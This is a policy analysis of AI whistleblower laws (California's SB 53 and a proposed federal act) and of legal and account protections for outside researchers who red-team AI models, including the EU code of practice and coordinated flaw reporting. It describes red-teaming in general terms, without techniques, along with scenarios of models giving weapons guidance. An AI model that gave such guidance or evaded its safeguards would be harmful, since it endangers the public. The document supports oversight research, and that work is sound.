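The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), now in force, has the narrowest definition. It protects only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include the theft of model weights when it leads to death, injury or property damage, so a security engineer who guards the weights could argue that the definition fits, though an engineer who builds the product probably could not. Before suing over retaliation, a dismissed employee may have to show that a job description written by the company fits the definition.

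Covering contractors matters because AI companies use so many of them, often to test models. Outside evaluators are even harder to cover. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe researchers at independent testing organisations who partner with a developer to examine a model before release. These researchers may see the developer report results selectively, but the developer is neither their employer nor their client, so even the federal bill, which covers contractors, would not protect them.

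Narrow readings of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on corporate fraud, led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, according to Gitau and colleagues. Many failed because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company, and Congress had to amend the law in 2010. Drafters can avoid the same mistake by basing protection on a person's access to AI systems instead of their employer. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

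SB 53 and the federal bill also differ in which employers they cover. SB 53 binds only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known developers in that group on 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Training EleutherAI's largest Pythia model took less than one four-thousandth of the threshold. The federal bill has no size threshold and would apply to almost any business that pays someone to work on AI, including Hugging Face and small open-source laboratories.

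### What may be reported

SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a "foreseeable and material risk", or any breach of the transparency law. In both cases, they can report before any harm has happened. Press accounts are misleading on this point. The San Francisco Public Press reported that employees get protection only if a safety problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. This treats the list of "critical safety incidents" as a list of what staff may report, but in the enacted text the list only helps to define which employees are covered.

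The danger route is still narrow because it requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving weapons, certain unsupervised conduct by the model, or loss of control. Harm that a chatbot causes to individual teenagers in separate incidents would not qualify. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information that is already publicly available in much the same form.

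The second route may be more useful in practice. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that violates its own framework now breaks the law. Newsom's expert working group had pointed out that releasing a model against company safety policy might not be illegal. SB 53 partly closes that gap, because ordinary whistleblower law can now protect staff who report such violations. This works only if the framework's commitments are specific enough that a developer could clearly violate them.

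The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports of a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the words about responding. As they read it, an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite any cosmetic measure in its defence. They say no comparable federal statute has this requirement. The bill reduces the problem by protecting people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, but the simpler wording would be safer because it has three decades of case law.

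The federal bill also lists security lapses that could allow someone to steal state-of-the-art AI technology. This provision would matter less to a developer that publishes its weights, since anyone can download them. It could still apply to weights before release, or to unpublished training methods.

### How certain the person must be

Employees should not have to prove that a model would kill more than 50 people before they report it to the Attorney General, and SB 53 requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns on transparency and surveillance, still told the San Francisco Public Press that the law effectively requires a "crystal ball". The employee's belief has to concern a catastrophe of the size the law describes, and an engineer who finds a faulty safeguard may not know how many people it could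 hurt.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that terms such as "specific and substantial danger" are subjective, and that researchers often disagree about what is risky. They preferred existing law, with its clear test of illegality. That would give companies more certainty, but it would leave staff unprotected when they report risks that don't involve breaking the law, which is the gap the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about.

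SB 53 uses the same casualty threshold for the company's duties and for the employee's protection. A drafter could keep the threshold for the duties and drop it for the protection. Limiting expensive duties to very large risks makes sense, but an unnecessary employee report mostly just takes up some of an official's time.

### To whom

All five texts direct reports to officials, and most also protect reports within the company. Bullock and Arnold think this is the right way to protect trade secrets, because a disgruntled employee could not use the law as cover for giving technical information to a competitor. SB 53 adds some protection after a report arrives by exempting it from California's public records law and requiring officials to weigh trade secrets and national security before passing it on.

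SB 53's whistleblower clause does not list the state's Office of Emergency Services as a recipient, even though the office receives reports of critical safety incidents, including from the public. An employee who uses the incident form instead of writing to the Attorney General may have to rely for protection on the general labour law, which requires a suspected breach of law. Legislators could easily fix this by adding the office to the list.

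Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect public disclosure in the federal bill, except for classified information. An employee could go public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They acknowledge that protecting direct disclosure to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. It would come closest to what the letter's signatories asked for, but the bill would lose its best answer to concerns about trade secrets, since employees could disclose information directly to the public instead of to an official.

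### Burden of proof and remedies

Employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Because the two sides dispute the reason for the firing, the case shows why the burden of proof matters.

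SB 53 splits the burden of proof between the employee and the developer, as its March draft did. The employee must show that the protected report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. The federal bill borrows a similar rule from aviation law. Gitau and colleagues would add a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. An earlier California law, SB 497, already contains such a presumption, but the whistleblower section of SB 53 doesn't repeat it.

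California's SB 53 offers whistleblowers quicker relief than the federal bill, though the federal remedies are more generous. Under SB 53, a court can order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the law, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The judge must also consider whether the treatment of one person would discourage others from speaking up. Successful plaintiffs may recover their legal fees. The federal bill offers reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation, but employees must first complain to the Department of Labor and may have to wait 180 days before going to court, with no injunction available in the meantime.

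The value of double back pay depends heavily on whether it includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half is equity and the engineer loses a year's pay, double back pay comes to about $1.1 million, but only $557,000 if a court counts just the cash. The engineer might also lose unvested shares from earlier years. Gitau and colleagues say case law on unvested equity is unsettled, so they want the bill to name it.

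The texts also treat silencing agreements differently. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from signing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. The federal bill makes its rights unwaivable, including through forced arbitration, but it doesn't punish a company for putting a waiver in a contract, so the waiver can still silence employees who believe it is valid. Gitau and colleagues propose copying a securities rule that bans employers from impeding reports in any way. That rule would still allow a non-disparagement agreement that clearly permits reports to officials and bans only public criticism.

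### Anonymous internal channels

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors quarterly, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. The March draft had applied the channel requirement to every developer that spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. By LawAI's count in January 2026, the enacted version covered only OpenAI.

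The sponsors said that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal channels, so the requirement would make an emerging practice compulsory. That makes it easy for those companies to meet, and perhaps not very ambitious. Sending monthly updates to an anonymous whistleblower requires a two-way messaging system that hides the person's identity. Narrow coverage also makes anonymity harder to protect, because if only a dozen people are responsible for a particular risk, managers may be able to guess who wrote the report. Opening the channel to all staff and contractors would make the writer harder to identify.

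### A contractor and a falsified test

Suppose a self-employed contractor tests a large developer's new model shortly before release and finds that it gives expert help with a biological weapon. A manager changes the result to a pass. The contractor reports this to an office that the relevant law recognises, and the company ends the contract.

SB 1047 would have protected the contractor. It covered contractors and required developers to assess dangerous capabilities and keep the results, so a falsified result would be evidence of a breach. The March 2025 draft of SB 53 would have protected the contractor only if "employee" included contractors, as the San Francisco Public Press says early drafts did. In that case, the contractor could have reported the weapon risk itself, but a report of the falsification alone might not have been protected until the company made a false statement based on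 it.

SB 53 as enacted does not protect the contractor. The Assembly's privacy committee noted in its September 2025 analysis that outside testers and auditors had lost protection. A staff tester who saw the same thing would have a strong case under SB 53. The federal bill would cover the contractor, and a company would struggle to argue that altering a failed test was an appropriate response. New York's labour law would cover a contractor working there who reasonably believed that the release endangered the public.

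### An engineer and a security flaw

Suppose an engineer who maintains the same company's billing system finds a flaw that would let outsiders copy the weights of an unreleased frontier model. The engineer tells a manager, gets no response, reports the flaw to a recognised office, and loses a promotion.

SB 1047 would probably have protected the engineer, since it covered all employees and required cybersecurity safeguards. The March draft of SB 53 also covered all employees but protected only reports of critical risks and false statements. The engineer would have needed reason to think that a thief could use the model to cause a catastrophe, or that the company had lied about how it managed such risks.

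The special clause in SB 53 as enacted does not cover the engineer, because billing work does not involve critical safety incidents. The general labour law still applies, and SB 53 expressly preserves the right of other employees to report breaches of its rules. A large developer must publish its practices for securing unreleased weights and follow them, so ignoring the flaw may well be a breach. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has no such duty, so its engineer might have no protection at all.

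The federal bill handles this case best because it explicitly covers security lapses that could allow theft, so the engineer wouldn't need to show any danger to the public. In New York, the engineer would have to reasonably believe that the flaw broke a law or threatened public health or safety. A flaw that exposed only the company's commercial secrets would not be enough.

### How SB 53's coverage shrank

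Most of the differences between the Californian texts arose between 2 and 5 September 2025, when legislators replaced dozens of lines of SB 53. They removed protection for contractors and limited it to employees with safety responsibilities. The Assembly's privacy committee listed the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Newsom's working group had recommended covering employees, contractors and third parties.

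It is unclear who asked for the change. Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details. His staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group, and said that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance", but this doesn't show that either organization proposed the narrower definition.

Two early supporters regretted the result. The Signals Network, a non-profit that represents technology whistleblowers, found it "concerning" that the bill now protected fewer people. Rosenberg said Oakland Privacy had wanted fairly broad, standard protections, and complained that legislators had "winnowed" them to certain people in certain parts of a company. Both groups were still on the committee's list of supporters on 11 September, though the committee warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions. After a late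 amendment, such a list may include groups that supported only the earlier version of the bill.

Encode, a co-sponsor, defended the compromise. Its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, said that protecting too many people would sharply increase the number who might use the protection unfairly against companies. He wanted to protect the public while taking seriously the laboratories' concerns about trade secrets and being dragged into disputes.

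Covering more people would probably lead to more claims, some of them weak, but the concern about secrets is less convincing. A contractor who writes to the Attorney General exposes no more secrets than an employee who does the same, and the law already limits who may receive the report. Encode has also endorsed the federal bill, which covers contractors, so its defence of SB 53 seems more like a compromise to get that bill passed than a principle about who deserves protection.

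### The federal bill's prospects

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. Jay Obernolte, who has also led efforts to block state AI laws, introduced the House version with Ted Lieu, a Democrat. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. More than a year later, PolicySoup's page tracking the bill still showed it in the Senate committee that first received it. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were urging Congress to strengthen the bill. Like the CREATE AI Act, it will expire if this Congress doesn't pass it.

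Gitau and colleagues published their amendments in July 2026 for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. Besides the changes already described, the amendments would protect people who report breaches of state AI laws or refuse orders they reasonably believe are illegal. They would also let courts grant early injunctions and protect foreign staff whose visas depend on their employer, who might have to leave the country if fired.

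They also want fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, and prison sentences of up to a year for individuals who deliberately retaliate, or up to five years in aggravated cases. A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $50 million per violation. Penalties this large might deter a firm that can easily afford double back pay, but they would also give industry a reason to fight a bill it had largely left alone. Covering outside evaluators and deleting the "appropriately respond" wording would help more people and provoke less opposition, so a sponsor with limited time should probably start with those changes.

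### Use of the laws in 2026

No lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower section appears to have become public. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year from 1 January 2027, which should give the first official sign of whether anyone is using the section.

A 2026 lawsuit shows how the older law works. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) alleges that xAI fired the law firm's client, the engineer Devin Kim, for pressing safety concerns about xAI's chatbot, Grok. According to the complaint, Kim warned that Grok might give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons, and asked for stronger testing. His supervisor allegedly replied to such concerns that "AI safety is useless". The company dismissed him on 15 September 2025, in the week he planned to present his work on Grok's biases to its leaders.

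SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025), so Kim is relying on the general labour law. His lawyers therefore have to connect his warnings to illegal conduct. They argue that he believed Grok's answers could break laws on weapons and arms proliferation, and that xAI's conduct raised issues under consumer protection and other laws. Under SB 53, a warning about biological weapons might have qualified as a report of danger without any link to illegal conduct, but his complaints about political and racial bias would not have. xAI could also have disputed whether an engineer who ran research tools and data platforms was "responsible" for managing catastrophic risks, even though he had taken on safety projects.

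### What open-source advocates have said

Safety organisations have publicly supported whistleblower protection. The Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research backed SB 53, as did its two sponsors from the safety camp. Encode, the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the federal bill, along with two whistleblower groups and an anti-fraud coalition, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

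There is little record of open-source advocates' positions. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI are not among those six, and do not appear on either side of the Assembly committee's register for SB 53. Their absence is not evidence of support or opposition, since an organisation may agree with a bill without writing to the committee, or may state its view elsewhere.

The closest thing to an endorsement comes from Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a firm with a commercial stake in open models. Bullock and Arnold report that he reacted favourably to AI whistleblower bills such as SB 53. His reaction dates from June 2025 or earlier, when SB 53 was still mainly about whistleblowers. The San Francisco Public Press later reported that Andreessen Horowitz had helped fund a political committee that tried to weaken New York's RAISE Act. Casado's approval of a narrow bill doesn't establish his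 firm's position on broader ones, let alone the position of the open-source non-profits.

Anyone who wants to present whistleblower protection as common ground will therefore need to ask these organisations directly about a specific text. The federal bill would be a good choice because it would bind both these organisations, as employers, and the large closed laboratories.

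## Protecting outside researchers who test AI models

Whistleblower laws protect people who work for an AI company. A researcher who tests a closed model from outside, through an ordinary customer account, depends on the company's terms of service, which often forbid the test. Banning requests for hate speech or weapons instructions makes sense for most customers, but a researcher doing red teaming, which means testing a system by playing the part of an attacker, has to make such requests to find out whether the safeguards work. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited much of this work.

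The paper reports known suspensions of researchers' accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. It withholds most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, but it does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

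The danger of a lawsuit is harder to document. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it has authorised. But in the paper's examples, the researchers who have faced legal threats worked on ordinary computer security or social media. In the closest AI case, OpenAI defended itself against a copyright suit by alleging that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence.

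Fear can still change what people study. Some researchers told colleagues who worked on the paper that they waited to see what happened to whoever went first, investigated milder flaws, or shared findings only with people they knew. The paper acknowledges that this sample is skewed because it includes only people who did safety research anyway, and the number who gave up is unknown.

### Lawsuits, accounts and access

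Suppose a researcher wants to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful advice to people in distress. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue over the test, but it can still close the researcher's account. A technical safe harbour stops the company from suspending or slowing the account because of good-faith work. The researcher can then finish the test, but with no more access than any other customer.

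A right of access goes further by giving the researcher something that customers can't get, such as a version of the model with fewer safeguards, a look at its internal workings, or data on how people use it. Access is of limited use without the other two protections, because the company could withdraw it after an embarrassing result.

People often use "safe harbour" to mean a promise not to sue researchers, protection for their accounts, or deeper access to models. The promise requires almost nothing of a company. Protecting accounts requires staff who can tell researchers from criminals, and deeper access may expose trade secrets or a model that will answer dangerous questions. Two organisations that both support "protection for researchers" may therefore agree only on the promise not to sue, and may not discover this until someone drafts the text.

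### The March 2024 proposal

In a paper published on 5 March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors asked companies to voluntarily adopt a legal and a technical safe harbour covering research into any flaw, including every kind of output that a usage policy forbids. Companies' existing promises mostly covered traditional security problems such as account break-ins.

Longpre and colleagues adapted their definition of good faith from a policy that the US Department of Justice issued in 2022 for security research. The researcher must be working only to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Researchers would also have to follow rules on privacy and on warning the company before they publish.

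The proposal's main concern is who applies this definition. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, so either company could rule against a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. Under the proposal, researchers could instead justify their conduct in court.

Courts are too slow to resolve disputes over suspended accounts, so the paper proposes two other arrangements. In one, companies would let universities, non-profits or public bodies approve researchers and give them access keys. Each institution would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. NAIRR, the federal public compute programme, could help choose the institutions, and the paper suggests EleutherAI as one of them. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data.

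The other arrangement relies on registration and appeal. Before starting, researchers would tell the company who they are, where they work, which forbidden topics they intend to test and for how long. The company could suspend any unregistered account that its systems flagged. If the researcher had registered, staff would check that they belong to a recognised institution, compare the flagged activity with the plan, and look for breaches of the disclosure rules. If the company still had doubts, it could suspend the account and explain why to the institution. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

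### Company policies in early 2024

The paper compares Cohere with the six companies whose terms it criticises. None of the seven had a full legal safe harbour for safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere had partial ones, and Google, Inflection and Midjourney had none. Cohere allowed adversarial testing if researchers reported what they found, but made no explicit legal promise.

Suspended researchers had few ways to respond. There was evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. No company told users which request had broken the rules and why, though Google and Inflection gave some general explanation.

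After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour in late January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the authors thought the scope was still unclear. A private request to a company can therefore work much faster than a bill, but the company can reverse the change just as quickly.

### Signers and authors from the two camps

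More than 350 people signed an open letter released with the paper. According to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), the letter called for a legal safe harbour and for independent reviewers to judge researchers' applications, partly so that companies would not select their own evaluators.

Open-source advocates were involved in both the letter and the paper. Executives from Hugging Face and Mozilla signed the letter, according to a news report by Lucas Mearian. Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI co-wrote the paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which EleutherAI lists on its website. Sayash Kapoor, one of the lead authors, was a senior fellow at Mozilla, according to the biographies in the Knight First Amendment Institute's blog post of the same title, which introduced the letter.

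The connection with the safety camp is looser. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* thanks Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for their advice. Both work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. They had also argued, in a paper with Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and others, that rigorous audits need deeper access than ordinary customers have. Longpre later presented the safe harbor paper at an event run by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, where he added that researchers also fear losing the chance of a job at a company they upset.

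Advice and an invitation to speak show interest, but they don't commit a safety organisation to the proposal. Similarly, an executive's signature on the letter doesn't necessarily commit an open-source organisation. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), which belongs to neither camp, did support the letter in its own name, and noted that one of its people had helped write it. The letter is better evidence of joint advocacy by individuals than by their organisations.

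### The request for a copyright exemption

The US Copyright Office was already considering a narrower legal remedy. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works, but every three years the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions on the Office's recommendation (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024). Security researchers had won an exemption in an earlier round. In June 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research into bias in generative AI.

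The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption in October 2024. One reason was a lack of evidence that section 1201 significantly deterred this kind of research, according to *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* by HackerOne, which runs programmes for companies that invite outsiders to report flaws. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office gave a different reason, saying that the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). She added that the Office was not judging the policy behind the request.

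Losing on that ground still helped researchers, because if questioning a chatbot doesn't bypass a digital lock, they don't need an exemption from section 1201's ban on bypassing such locks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the reasoning as confirmation that common research techniques do not violate section 1201. But a company could still sue a researcher under the hacking law or for breach of contract, or close the researcher's account.

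Abandoned research leaves little evidence, and a survey of researchers who continued their work will miss it. Advocates would have a stronger case for a bill if they had dated records, such as suspension notices or project plans that a university's lawyers rejected.

### Reporting flaws to more than one company

Researchers who have permission to test a model may still not know where to send their results. This is a particular problem in AI because the same flaw often affects several companies' models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors for reporting such flaws. Researchers would fill in a standard report describing the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and how often it occurs. A new coordination centre would pass the report to every affected company and later to the public.

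The proposal also rewords the safe harbour so that a company would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken its rules for testers. Researchers would no longer have to prove good intentions, which is difficult.

The 34 authors came from 24 organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper is closer to joint drafting than the 2024 letter was. But the Centre mainly does research, and the authors' affiliations aren't official endorsements.

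By 2026 part of the coordination centre existed as software. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields for one of OpenAI's to 53 for one run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The paper's new system has six required fields and can send one report to many recipients. It doesn't store reports centrally, because a central store would attract attackers.

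Better forms do not remove the legal risk, and Longpre and colleagues still call safe harbour protections "essential". The consultation does not show support from the safety camp, although the paper has a category for "AI Safety Orgs". The four organisations in it are Humane Intelligence and AI Village, which organise public testing of AI; Thorn, a child-protection group; and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI companies. None is a group outside the industry that campaigns mainly against catastrophic risk.

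### Company promises since 2025

IBM's February 2025 policy shows how slowly the older approach has changed. It protects "Good Faith Security Research", using nearly the same definition as the Justice Department (IBM, 2025). That definition plainly covers a researcher who gets into a system through a software flaw, but it may not cover someone who finds that a model gives racist advice.

HackerOne (2026) addressed this gap in January with a standard promise for AI research, which its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a firm that builds a product on somebody else's model can't make the promise on behalf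 of the model's developer. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer in its announcement, but doesn't say that Anthropic has adopted the promise.

Companies also invite outsiders to test models before release. OpenAI has done this since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Invited testers may get much better access than the public, but the company sets the terms of their work.

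In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared those terms at eight companies, relying partly on the companies' own survey answers. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review that could lead to redactions. OpenAI did the same for tests before release, but let evaluators publish freely about independent tests of released models. Google DeepMind did not name its evaluators, and its own staff wrote the reports. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, said evaluators could publish without its approval once a model was released. The comparison found no mention of outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

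OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access it gave an outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind reported between three and five weeks. That may be enough to run a prepared set of tests, but it leaves little time to follow up a surprising result.

### The European code of practice

The European Union has gone furthest towards combining all three remedies. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models.

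The safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, covers models that could cause harm on a very large scale (European Commission, 2025). After putting such a model on the market, a developer must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning where it exists. Developers are exempt from this requirement if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process.

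A company that signs also promises not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or for publishing their findings. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

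The weakness is that the promise against retaliation covers only the evaluators a company selects. Companies must publish their selection criteria, but a researcher who was turned down or never applied would need some other protection.

| Text | Lawsuits | Accounts | Deeper access | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 proposal | Company promises not to sue | Approval by an outside institution, or registration and appeal | No | For lawsuits, anyone who follows the rules; for accounts, mainly researchers at recognised institutions |
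| HackerOne promise, 2026 | Company promises not to sue and helps against third-party claims | Limited exemption from terms of service | No | Anyone doing good-faith AI research on the company's own systems |
| EU code, 2025 | No legal retaliation | No technical retaliation | Yes, including the version with the fewest safeguards | Independent evaluators chosen by the company under published criteria |

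### Vetted researchers or anyone

A legal safe harbour can cover anyone, because a court can look at what the person did. Account protection is harder to offer to everyone, because the company has to decide quickly whether to trust a stranger, and an institution's name is the easiest thing to check.

That shortcut would exclude some useful people. Southen, the main example in the 2024 paper, is an independent artist and would pass the paper's test only if a recognised institution agreed to act as sponsor. As with public compute, open-source advocates have good reason to object to rules that leave out volunteers and others without an institution.

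Safety advocates have good reason to want vetting when a model will answer questions about pathogens. The two concerns apply to different remedies, so a drafter can set different conditions for each. For example, anyone who follows the rules could have legal protection, registered researchers could keep their accounts, and only vetted evaluators would get versions with fewer safeguards. The EU code already allows companies to vary selection criteria and security measures by level of access.

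### How long to wait before publishing

A company needs time to fix a flaw before it becomes public, but if the company controls the publication date, it can bury the finding. The EU code's limit of 30 business days, about six weeks, is a reasonable default. The code allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk. It would be better for an independent body to decide when that exception applies, since the company will nearly always see some risk in publishing.

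Timing publication is harder when several models share a flaw. Under the EU wording, the period starts separately for each company, when it learns of the finding. If a researcher tells one company on 1 March and another on 1 April, the second could delay publication for up to a month after the first company's period ends. Sending the same report to all the companies at once, as FLARE-AI allows, avoids this. Longpre and Appel would have their coordination centre set the period and handle requests to extend it.

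For an open-weight model, the delay should also give users time to download a corrected version, even though some never will.

### Which hazards to exclude

Sexual images of children are the clearest exclusion. In some places, producing or even possessing them is a crime whatever the purpose, and a company can't waive criminal law. Of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI review, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such material. FLARE-AI screens for this material at the start and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

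Excluding every dangerous subject from the protection would be a mistake, especially for safety advocates, who most want independent tests on biology and weapons. A clause could instead require researchers to stop testing once they have enough evidence, store the output securely, and send the details only to the developer and a public agency. The published report could then give the failure rate without the dangerous answers.

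Companies may also want these protections to exclude research that could get them sued. In its terms, Midjourney threatened users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money, which could worry someone testing its model for plagiarism. Neither open-source nor AI safety advocates have much reason to accept this exclusion, because it would leave researchers unprotected when their findings create legal trouble for the company, which is when they most need protection.

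### Voluntary promise or statute

A company can broaden its promise to researchers faster than a legislature can pass a law. OpenAI took only weeks to do so in 2024. Companies can also adapt their promises as they learn what researchers do. But a promise binds only the company that makes it, the company can usually withdraw it at any time, and prosecutors can still bring charges.

The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith researchers covers security research, as CyberScoop noted in its report on the HackerOne promise. Prosecutors could extend the policy to AI safety research without a new law, but a later administration could withdraw it. Longpre and colleagues therefore think reliable protection from criminal charges may require a statute.

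In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the case to government for protecting outside researchers who test AI models. They pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not fill this gap because it does not cover outside testers.

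A short statute could bar companies from suing over good-faith research and define that research by what researchers do. It would need no agency and very little money. Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension involves more judgement, so legislators could leave the details to a code of practice, as the EU did. They could still require companies to give reasons for a suspension and allow an independent appeal.

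### People who falsely claim to be researchers

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not get protection just by calling themselves safety researchers, because protection would depend on their conduct, which a court or reviewer would judge afterwards. Anyone who had broken the law or ignored the disclosure rules would get no protection. Malicious users already disregard the terms of service, so a strict ban mostly discourages people who intend to obey it.

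This answer works well for lawsuits, because the company can still sue a criminal and loses only the ability to sue someone who behaved properly. It works less well for accounts, because a reviewer who exposes a fraud a month later can't take back instructions for making a weapon. Registration helps, since an impostor would need a plausible plan and an institution willing to vouch for it, but somebody could still misuse a genuine researcher's account. The paper says that the objections deserve fuller discussion and that the trade-offs need more evidence.

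For the most dangerous subjects, a company should probably be able to suspend an account before hearing an appeal. A few weeks' interruption is tolerable for a registered researcher if the reviewer is independent and the deadline is firm. Suspending first would be much harder to justify for research into bias or plagiarism, where a delay in stopping an impostor does little damage.

### Open weights as a form of access

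A researcher who has downloaded a model can test it on a private computer, without an account that the developer could suspend. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason why much of the research they knew of used Meta's Llama models. Downloaded weights also let researchers examine a model's internal workings, and they stay the same from one test to the next, while a company can change or retire a closed model during a study.

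Open-source advocates argue that releasing a model is itself a safety measure. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". Its signers include Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology.

Safety advocates answer that researchers can have deep access without everyone else having it too. Under the EU code, a developer can provide an online connection, let evaluators work on its premises or on its hardware, or publish the weights. With any of the first three methods, evaluators can test a version with few safeguards, and the developer can still withdraw it if something goes wrong. But the developer also controls how long the test lasts. OpenAI reported two or three weeks, whereas a laboratory can keep a model with published weights for years.

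Researchers who test open-weight models can also face legal risks. Under Llama 2's licence, users lost their rights if they relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation, and Meta could revoke access at its own discretion. A safe harbour for research on open-weight models would have to cover the licence as well as any online service.
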